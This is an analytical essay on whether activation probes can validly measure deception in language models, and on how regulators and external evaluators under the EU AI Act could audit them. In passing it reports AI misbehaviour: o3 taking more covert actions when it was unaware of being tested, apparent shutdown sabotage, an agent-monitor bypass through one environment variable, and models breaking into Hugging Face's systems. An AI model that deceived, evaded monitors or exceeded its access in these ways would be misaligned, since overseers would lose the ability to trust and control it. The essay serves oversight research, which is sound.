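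The best reply to the worry about correlates is that researchers can use training data that separates the trait from the correlates they know about. Von Klinski and colleagues built a new probe from simple facts, adding questions on which the system prompt told the model always to answer incorrectly, so that the obedient answer was the false one. The new probe made no errors on the three tests and had an AUROC of 0.98 on the role-play answers with a shared prompt. The perfect scores are unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data to produce them. The role-play result is more impressive because the training data contained no role-play characters.

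A probe that passes the known tests may still track something that only correlates with the trait. On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but had an AUROC of 0.17 on role play with a shared prompt.

Deceptiveness may also be more than one trait. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared probes in Gemma 2 9B based on 16 descriptions of deception and grouped them into five clusters by how closely their scores agreed. The control probes formed their own cluster, which is some evidence that the deception probes detect something real. But a single deceptiveness score may combine several tendencies that a regulator would want to see separately.

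### What counts as deception in a model?

Controls can't help if the labels are wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

They use a dog and a poker player to show what a label has to distinguish. A dog that whines to go out and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. To tell these apart, an observer could check whether the apparent deceiver changes tactics when the other party becomes sceptical, but a single transcript doesn't allow that check. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be more like the dog.

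Role play is another reason to doubt that a probe measures the trait it is named after. In one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, a secret service agent has to answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with descriptions of its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be most likely to send such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher. The model may have been writing a liar's dialogue as a novelist would, without trying to deceive anyone.

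A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the new identity. They think Gemini had come to believe the prompt, in which case its false answers were honest mistakes. Observers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety, but with a language model both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain.

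Smith and colleagues considered several workarounds and found all of them incomplete. Researchers can look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, but they still need to establish what the model believes. They can take labels from the model's written reasoning, as Cooney and colleagues did, but this doesn't test a detector on deception that the model never writes down. They can train a belief into a model, but then they have to check that the model actually holds it. Smith and colleagues also accept that a detector built on simple cases might work on harder ones, but nobody can currently test this.

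The role-play experiment depends on the same choice of definition. When a model plays a flat-earther, von Klinski and colleagues count its answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This rule is sensible for protecting users, who receive the same false statement whatever the reason for it. But anyone who thinks that playing a role isn't lying would say that a deception probe should ignore these answers.

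Smith and colleagues don't consider the problem hopeless, and they recommend studying agents, whose actions can contradict their words. For example, if a coding agent reports that it ran the tests but the log shows it didn't, there is much less to argue about than in a conversation.

The Code partly avoids this problem because it defines deception by behaviour and the false beliefs it produces, so a provider doesn't have to prove intent. Researchers could label a transcript by whether it would systematically mislead a reader. However, the main reason to use a probe is to find models that behave well in tests but would deceive people elsewhere. The transcripts from those tests would mislead no one, so researchers would label them all honest.

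### Random networks and rival explanations

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. It identified brain regions that supposedly predicted emotions, because the researchers had deliberately made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports similar results from untrained neural networks with random weights.

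In one experiment, the researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older language model. They then trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the real model did much better than guessing, but they did not do significantly better than the probes on the random copies at any layer. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only the probes on the real model's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. Much of the information is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers.

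The test behind these comparisons is simple. If B is the number of random copies and k is the number that do at least as well as the real model, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random copies match the real model, p is 4/101, or about 4 percent. With 20 copies, p is below the usual 5 percent limit only if none of them matches the real model, which gives 1/21, or about 4.8 percent.

Probes for geographic location did clearly better on the final layers of the small model Pythia-160m than on copies with random layers, so real structure can pass this test. To test a deception probe, a provider could run the same transcripts through a randomised copy of its model and train a new probe on the activations. Because the randomised copy has no beliefs to contradict, if the new probe separated lies from honest answers equally well, the original result would show only that the texts differed.

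Random baselines don't rule out the possibility that several explanations fit a trained network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that could each do the whole task alone. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with each other.

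As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced that number. These are toy networks, and large language models might not have the same problem, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably want someone to show why they wouldn't.

Probes have a simpler version of the problem. In the earlier example with two activations, honest answers averaged (1, 2) and deceptive ones (3, 1). One probe could flag any answer whose first number is above 2, and another could flag any answer whose second number is below 1.5. Both classify the two averages correctly, but only the first would flag a new answer at (3, 2). When a probe reads thousands of activations and is trained on a few hundred examples, many directions can fit the training data perfectly.

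Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts behaviour well enough to be useful. This is a good defence of a probe used as a detector, as long as the probe has proved accurate on the kind of case where it will be used. A provider could also build several probes from different samples of the examples and report how often they disagree on new answers. Frequent disagreement would mean that the examples don't determine what the probe measures.

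### Information a model holds but may not use

A probe shows that someone can read a property from a model's activations, but the model may not use that property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of why it is hard to tell whether it does. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two internal parts, A and B. Its output is 1 if either part is 1, so A predicts the output perfectly.

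Suppose a researcher switches A off. The output doesn't change, because B still carries the signal, so the researcher might conclude that the network doesn't use A. But forcing A to 1 makes the output 1 even when the input is 0, which shows that A can affect the output.

Making a model deceptive by steering it along a direction doesn't show that the model uses that direction when it lies without steering, because the intervention may activate pathways that are normally dormant. Removing a direction tests whether the model needs it, but a backup pathway can hide the effect. Ghosh's removal experiment therefore shows that the truth directions weren't necessary for the false answers, but they may still have contributed to them.

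*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* reports that detection and control don't always go together for deception either. Behaviour can also change without a visible change in the activations that a tool checks. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes DarkIdol, a model whose safety behaviour had changed while the patterns in its middle layers stayed intact. The paper calls this the main limitation of its method and suggests that it applies to activation-only safety probing more broadly.

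How much this matters depends on what the provider claims. Gupta and colleagues distinguish claims about behaviour from claims about internal causes and want different evidence for each. A provider can support the claim that high scores tend to accompany lies with good predictions on new cases alone. Claiming that its model lacks a mechanism for deception requires causal evidence, and the provider would also have to rule out backup pathways.

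### New versions of a model

Even a valid probe may fail on the next version of the model, though the evidence is mixed. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. Further training had rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on one set of prompts and −0.015 to +0.053 on another. Apparently, the direction can rotate this far while the old boundary still separates safe prompts from unsafe ones.

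Duan (2026) found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that updates that store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory mostly left probes intact, but fine-tuning often made them unreliable. Probes for private information degraded most, while those for refusals were fairly stable. Reliability also depends on the type of probe. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), one type predicted whether a model would get a task right with an AUROC of about 0.75, even on much later versions from the same training run, while another type's AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

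Tsatsos measured how well the probes ranked prompts, not whether an old threshold still worked, so the good results don't conflict with the threshold failures that Shire and Kim found.

Duan found that realigning the new model's activations with the old model's fixed every failed probe that needed repair, without any new labelled examples. To confirm that a repaired deception probe tracked deception, though, a provider would still need labelled lies from the new version, and researchers lack reliable labels for deception.

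Any measurement can also stop tracking a trait once training or incentives target the score, just as exam results become less informative when schools teach to the test.

### Behavioural tests by the same standard

Behavioural benchmarks have many of the same weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues cite the data behind *Measuring what Matters*, in which four of nine safety benchmarks don't define what they are meant to measure and eight have no human baseline. They also checked DeceptionBench, which has a reported 97.1 percent agreement with human graders, and found that 18 percent of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to decide what was true.

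The measured rate of misalignment can depend as much on how answers are scored as on the model. Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of answers using different AI judges and different rules for borderline scores, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

Behavioural tests need controls too. Researchers often fine-tune a model on harmful material and measure how much its general behaviour worsens. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9 percent of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A rate of 6 percent after harmful training would therefore be little evidence that the harmful content made the difference. Similarly, a later investigation found that ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task explained much of the shutdown sabotage that had looked like self-preservation in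 some models.

The doubts about role play and belief apply to behavioural tests too, since a MASK transcript is hard to label whether or not anyone looks at the activations. But behavioural tests have an advantage. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, a benchmark at least measures something well defined: how well a model does on a given set of tasks under a given scoring rule. If a model makes false statements in four of 2,000 scenarios, that result is still true even if nobody agrees on whether the model meant to deceive. A deceptiveness score may tell us little about the model if it turns out not to measure deceptiveness.

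### Which objections can better practice meet?

A careful provider can meet the Code's requirement of internal validity, which concerns accuracy within the test itself. Control tasks, text-only classifiers and randomised networks can all expose a probe that responds to the wrong thing. More varied training data can fix some of those faults, as the new probe from von Klinski and colleagues shows. Rechecking the AUROC and threshold solves much of the problem that new versions create. None of this requires a scientific breakthrough, and most of it costs little compared with training a large model.

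*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how researchers can set the rules in advance. The researchers set four conditions before they began, including 95 percent agreement between automatic grading and a human check. The human agreed with the grading on 195 of 200 answers, so it passed. One base model failed a negative control, a test in which the probe should have found nothing, and the researchers dropped that model.

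External validity is much harder to establish for deception, because the score has to indicate what the model does outside the test. Researchers would need cases of real deception that they could label without relying on the probe. Getting them will require scientific advances, above all a better account of what models believe and when a prompt changes those beliefs. To support a claim that a model has no deceptive mechanism, researchers would also need better ways to find every pathway that could produce deception. Broader data can rule out some rival explanations, but no current method can show that only one is left.

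How hard it is to validate a probe depends on the trait. Smith and colleagues note that testers can readily measure sycophancy from behaviour, so a provider could compare a sycophancy probe with what the model does in ordinary conversations. The provider could probably make a respectable case for external validity now, although the same conversations would make the probe less necessary. A probe for strategic deception would add the most, but providers would have the least evidence to check it against.

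Until that changes, a provider could at least give its probe a narrower name. "Deceptiveness" implies a claim about the model's intentions that no current probe can support. "Detects answers that contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant" is clumsy, but researchers can test whether a probe does that.

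## Can an outsider check the measurement?

Even a modestly named probe needs to be tested by someone other than the provider, because the provider has an interest in a good score. Brundage (2026) argues that people outside the leading AI companies have no dependable means of verifying what those companies claim about safety and security. Outsiders have some of this difficulty even with benchmark results, and scores computed from activations are harder still to check.

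### Why an internal score is hard to repeat

An outsider can often check a benchmark result by downloading the questions, putting them to the model through the same paid service that any customer uses, and grading the answers. The score may differ slightly because models answer with some randomness, but the outsider can see every question and answer.

An outsider has little of what is needed to check a probe on a closed model. Customers receive text and sometimes output probabilities, but not activations. The provider has usually built the probe for its own model, so no one else has a copy to test. The provider can also choose the layer, the token rule and the threshold after seeing which combination gives the best result. People who run benchmarks make choices too, such as how to word a prompt, but an outsider with ordinary access can try the alternatives.

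Research on open models shows that access helps outsiders check a measurement. Cooney and colleagues could trace the 96 percent detection rate to an apparent coding mistake because Goldowsky-Dill's team had released its code. If a company had published only the percentage, nobody outside the company could have found the mistake.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes two kinds of outside assessment, and both apply here. A confirmatory assessment examines how the developer did its own tests, for example by repeating them. A robustness assessment tests the same safety claim by a different method. A probe could pass the first and fail the second, because a probe that detects disobedience instead of the property it is meant to measure will still give the same scores whenever it is rerun.

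An auditor would need different material for each check:

| Check | What the auditor needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the scores | Saved activations, the direction and the threshold | Mistakes in the arithmetic or code |
| Rerun the probe | The exact model version, the transcripts and a way to read activations | Activations that came from another version or other texts |
| Rebuild the probe | The training examples, labels, code and a record of discarded versions | Choices that flattered the result |
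| Try new cases | A way to run the auditor's own prompts and read the activations | A probe that works only on the provider's examples |
| Steer the model | A way to change activations | Whether the direction affects behaviour |

Recalculating the scores is the easiest check for a provider to allow. Suppose the provider ran 2,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each through a model with 5,000 activations per token at each layer. At two bytes per number, the activations from one layer would take up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. All 60 layers would take up 1.2 terabytes. But an auditor who received only the layer the provider chose couldn't tell whether the other 59 would have given a worse result.

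The record of discarded versions is the hardest item to verify, because a provider that tried 40 probes can hand over the files for only one. Before the audit, the provider could deposit a cryptographic hash of the finished probe's file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash would show whether the probe had changed since the deposit, but not how many others the provider had tried earlier.

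Testing on new cases largely avoids this problem. If a probe did well on the provider's data only by luck, that luck won't carry over to examples the provider has never seen, though the auditor needs enough of them. Suppose the provider says its probe catches 80 percent of lies. If it catches 13 of 20 new lies, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 41 to 85 percent, so the claim could still be right. If it catches 62 of 100, the interval is about 52 to 71 percent, and the claim is probably wrong for lies of that kind. The auditor also has to be sure that the new examples are lies, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that for strategic deception.

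### What evaluators receive under the Code

The Code of Practice provides for outside testing both before and after release, on different terms. Appendix 3.5, by Samwald and colleagues, covers the full risk assessment before release. Independent external evaluators must test the model in addition to the signatory's own staff. Both groups are entitled to adequate access, which includes activations "as appropriate". The external evaluators also receive information they would need to rebuild a probe, such as relevant training data and past evaluation results. Anyone who might get access to unreleased model parameters may first have to pass a background check.

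A signatory can avoid this testing if the model counts as similarly safe or safer compared with an earlier one. It can also avoid the testing if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In that case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the matching version with the fewest safety mitigations, and to the chains of thought of both where these exist. The list does not mention activations. A signatory may provide this access through an API, on its premises, on its own hardware, or by publishing the model's parameters. Only publishing the parameters would automatically let evaluators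 compute activations themselves.

The omission matters because models keep changing after release, and Shire and Kim found that an update can make a probe's threshold unreliable. Outside evaluators might therefore check a probe before release but have no right to check it again after an update that breaks it. They could still test the model's behaviour, and a signatory could choose to give them more access. Measure 3.5 lists supporting independent scientific study of a model's propensities as one possible monitoring method.

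Measure 3.5 protects evaluators more than Appendix 3.5 does. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. An evaluator working after release could therefore be freer to publish, while having fewer findings about the model's internals.

Evaluators have often received less than the Code describes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the Code's 20 business days. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers provided their most capable internal models, raw chains of thought and a wide range of non-public information. That is more access than evaluators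 usually get, but the list doesn't include activations, and the developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

Measure 7.3 at least requires the signatory to describe in its Model Report the access and resources that external evaluators received, unless the evaluators send this information to the AI Office themselves. The Office can therefore see whether anyone outside the company had the means to check a probe.

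### What the AI Office can demand

Lawfare describes three powers that the Act gives the AI Office, which are designed to escalate. Under Article 91, the Office can require a provider to supply documents and information, and it began making such requests in August 2026. For a probe, it could presumably ask for the code, the training examples and a list of every version the provider tried. The provider risks a fine if its answer is incomplete or misleading. This power is probably the best available protection against selective reporting, since testing the model cannot reveal which probes the provider discarded.

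Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit. According to the copy of the article on ai-act-law.eu, the Office may do this either when the information from Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. A probe score that the Office couldn't verify from documents would plausibly meet the first condition.

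Article 92 mentions access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code alone would not let anyone recompute a probe's score, because it describes the network's structure but does not contain the weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 fills this gap. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

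Under Article 2 of the regulation, the European Commission may request the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and access "to inspect and modify the system state" while someone interacts with it. Inspecting the state of a running model would ordinarily include reading its activations, and modifying that state would include steering, although the article doesn't use the word "activations". The Commission may also request every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and may set minimum requirements for speed. The provider must not impose constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

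Access under these powers must suit the aims of the evaluation, so a provider could object to handing over weights if a secure connection would be enough. If the evaluation leads towards a fine, the provider can examine the Commission's evidence. The provider receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed, and its outside technical experts can normally see the unredacted file under strict terms. If the AI Office relied on its own deceptiveness probe, it would therefore have to defend its choice of layer, labels and threshold.

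Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to comply with the Act or reduce a risk, and can ultimately restrict or withdraw a model. It can request mitigation measures based on an evaluation only if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. An unexplained probe score would hardly be enough on its own, but a score that led evaluators to transcripts of actual deception might be.

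| | Before release (Appendix 3.5) | After release (Measure 3.5) | Official evaluation (Article 92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Evaluators the signatory appoints | Evaluators the signatory selects by published criteria | The AI Office or experts the Commission appoints |
| Chains of thought | As appropriate | Yes, if available | On request |
| Reading activations | As appropriate | Not listed | On request |
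| Changing activations | Not mentioned, but possible as "other technical details" | Not listed | On request |
| Applies to | Signatories of the Code | Signatories of the Code | All providers of general-purpose models |

### How much access is enough?

Casper and colleagues made an early case for deeper access in 2024. *Expanding External Access* reports that they found *black-box* methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). A tester can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on which ones the tester thinks of. Full, or *white-box*, access allows many more kinds of test, including attacks on the activations. Tlaie and Farrell added in 2025 that evaluators with such access could look for hidden capabilities independently of how a company deploys the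 model.

The January 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues turns this argument into three access levels. Its authors believe that each matches one of the Code's standards:

- AL1 gives evaluators black-box access and minimal information. They can query the model and may see its reasoning. The paper equates this with "best practice" and suggests it for minor updates.
- AL2 gives them partial or *grey-box* access, which can include activations and logits, with substantial information about the model. The paper equates this with the "state of the art".
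- AL3 gives them white-box access and comprehensive information. They can change activations as well as read them. The paper equates this with "more innovative" methods and suggests it for models with a large jump in capabilities, or where the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

Under this scheme, an auditor could rerun a probe at AL2 but would need AL3 to repeat a steering experiment. This is awkward because steering can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, which is currently the most useful thing an internal method can add to an evaluation. If AL3 goes beyond the state of the art, a signatory could argue that Appendix 3.5 doesn't normally require it to let outsiders repeat that experiment. However, the levels have no official status and were designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, where the model's inclinations matter less than they do in tests for deception.

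Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, proposes a higher standard for loss of control, under which state-of-the-art access would include activations, fine-tuning and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also proposes that outside evaluators should be able to steer a model to reduce evaluation awareness if the company does so itself.

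Apollo's main experiment shows why testers need more than a model's text output. Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of the model o3. When they removed passages in which o3 considered whether it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. An evaluator who couldn't edit the reasoning would have seen only the lower rate that came with awareness of the test. But the researchers didn't edit activations, so the result is better evidence for deeper access in general than for probes. Apollo also evaluates models for leading developers, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

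The best part of the proposal is the rule that outsiders should get functionally equivalent access to whatever the provider's own evaluations relied on, unless the provider can show that this is unnecessary. If a provider put a deceptiveness score in its Model Report, an external evaluator could read the same activations. The rule is modest, because it requires nothing the provider hasn't already built. But a provider could keep outsiders away from its model's internals by never examining them itself. The AI Office would need a separate minimum standard to prevent that.

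### Model theft, trade secrets and cost

Developers have good reasons to be careful about sharing activations. *Expanding External Access* notes that even the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can reveal its size and details of its architecture. Activations and gradients give someone trying to steal the model more information, and researchers have shown ways to recover some of a model's parameters from such information. An evaluator who tests several companies' models could also accidentally reveal one company's methods to another. The developer's engineers also have to take time from other work to build and supervise the access.

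According to the paper, companies can probably manage these risks. The simplest compromise is an API that lets an evaluator use some internal methods while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. For a probe, the evaluator could send a text and a direction, and the server could return only the score.

Returning only scores reveals less than returning activations, but an evaluator with enough scores can reconstruct the activations. Each score is a dot product, so if there are 5,000 activations, an evaluator who requests scores for 5,000 independent directions on the same text has 5,000 equations and can solve for every activation. The developer would therefore have to limit the number of directions per text. The evaluator would also have to trust that the server was running the right model. Both problems are smaller if the evaluator works on the developer's premises under supervision.

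Cryptography could eventually reduce the need for trust. A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer that can run a calculation without exposing the data to the people involved. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. A provider could use such a proof to show that a particular model and a particular probe produced the reported score. *Expanding External Access* says these tools will probably need to become more efficient before companies can use them reliably at scale. Even a perfect proof would cover only the calculation. If the provider had labelled honest answers as lies, the score would be meaningless even though the proof was valid.

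Companies often protect secrets by logging what visitors do, but this conflicts with an evaluator's independence because a provider that sees the evaluator's prompts could train its model to do well on them. The Code therefore forbids signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external tests without permission, and the implementing regulation lets the Commission have logging switched off as far as needed to protect an evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Logs could sensibly record who connected and which files left the building, but not the prompts or scores.

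The objections about theft and secrecy are better reasons to control access than to refuse it. Developers already give their own employees access to activations, and an evaluator using a company laptop in a supervised room is arguably a smaller risk. The objection about cost is stronger for small providers, and the Code lets them ask the AI Office for support.

### Putting evaluators inside the company

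*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a GovAI paper, develops on-site work into a general scheme. Independent evaluators would get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. The paper recommends access comparable to that of senior alignment researchers or the company's own risk assessors, continuous assessment, and detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but could not redact findings just because it disliked them.

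The evidence so far comes from two visits. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents at Anthropic. Changing one environment variable, a setting that a program reads, let an agent's activity bypass the monitors. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An error in a probe could be just as hard for an outsider to spot, for example if the software saved activations from the wrong version of the model.

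In July and August, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators had planned to be on site for two days but stayed for six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to analyse, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI assistance that was often unreliable. They couldn't query the model involved, and they estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10 percent of the agents' activity.

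These visits show that embedded evaluators can find serious problems, but as the paper describes them, neither visit involved measuring anything from activations. The paper's list of things to examine for model alignment includes intermediate versions of the model, reasoning traces and training environments. It doesn't mention probes, but they would fit under another item, a developer's new alignment techniques and the evaluations that support them. An embedded evaluator would be well placed to check a probe, because they could ask the engineers which layers they had tried, look at the old experiment logs, and run new cases without any activations leaving the building.

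To ease companies' worries about reputation, the paper suggests exit clauses that could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. This would be damaging if providers used these assessments as conformity evidence. If five companies invited evaluators in and two withdrew after bad results, the public would see only the three favourable reports. The AI Office should at least learn that an assessment had started and why it had ended. The paper's own recommendation that evaluators keep editorial control supports this.

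Spending months inside a company could also make evaluators less independent. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that developers don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with developers, and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. It also asks companies to embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree. For a probe, two teams could each build their own version from the same activations. Comparing the answers each version flagged would show how much the original score depended on who built the probe.

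Embedded assessment still depends largely on voluntary promises. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to it. But when OpenAI said in September that outsiders could assess its models during training, it named no partner and set no access terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Martino Lena points out that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute before release, only days before making its commitment. Lena also mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the leading developers.

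The AI Office has started to consider what it should expect from embedded evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites proposals for an online workshop on the subject in January 2027. Its questions cover how long evaluators should stay, what they may publish, when a provider may redact or delay a report, and whether individual evaluators should rotate. Its examples of access include internal-only models, training data, deployment logs and monitoring systems. The list is open-ended but does not mention activations, so researchers who want to check internal measurements have a reason to respond.

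### Who is qualified to judge a probe?

Access is of little use to an evaluator who can't tell a good probe from a bad one. Appendix 3.5 requires external evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable security procedures, but it doesn't require knowledge of interpretability. An organisation with an excellent record of testing agents could therefore qualify to assess loss of control even if nobody there knew to check a probe by shuffling its labels.

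The AI Office is working on a more precise test. On 15 July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* introduces the resulting report, published on 21 October. Evaluators should know the risk, have the necessary evaluation skills, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts were broadly positive but wanted clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The report gives the Office's current views, which may change as the field develops.

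Financial independence is difficult to define when the company under test pays for the test. Banning payment would leave many evaluators without funds, but an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer has a reason to avoid upsetting it. A score can distinguish between these cases better than a yes-or-no rule. For internal measurements, it would help if the Office also scored evaluators by method, so that providers could see which ones had experience with probes.

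A signatory that can't find a qualified evaluator is allowed to go ahead without one. If the Office sets stricter requirements, signatories could use that exception more often, at least until more evaluators qualify. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes the number of qualified organisations as relatively small, and warns that embedded work may draw their staff away from pre-release testing.

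Separate rules apply to the experts whom the Commission appoints under Article 92. Uuk (2026) criticised the draft of those rules on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. Under the draft, the Commission would consider an expert's contracts with providers over the previous 12 months, whereas the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked in the pharmaceutical industry within the past three years. Uuk also wanted compulsory declarations of interest and a power to dismiss experts who lose their independence. The final regulation includes both, and requires the Commission to consider "at least" the previous 12 months.

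Because there are very few candidates, Uuk's proposal would let people come straight from AI companies until August 2028, provided they cut their current ties, and would tighten the rules after that. This seems a reasonable compromise for interpretability in particular, since someone who has built probes for a developer knows which choices can inflate a score. But they shouldn't assess a probe built by former colleagues.

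The AI Office doesn't need to employ all these specialists, because the Commission can keep a standing list of experts or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The panel is new and first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The EU also belongs to an international network of public institutes that completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports.

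With the weights, the examples and the code, a few specialists could probably rebuild a linear probe and test it on new cases within the 20 business days that the Code suggests, because fitting one takes little computing power. Checking one provider's score therefore looks feasible even for an understaffed regulator, but doing so for every provider and every major update would be much harder. The Office would have to choose which scores to check, and it should start with those that a provider uses to discount bad behavioural results.
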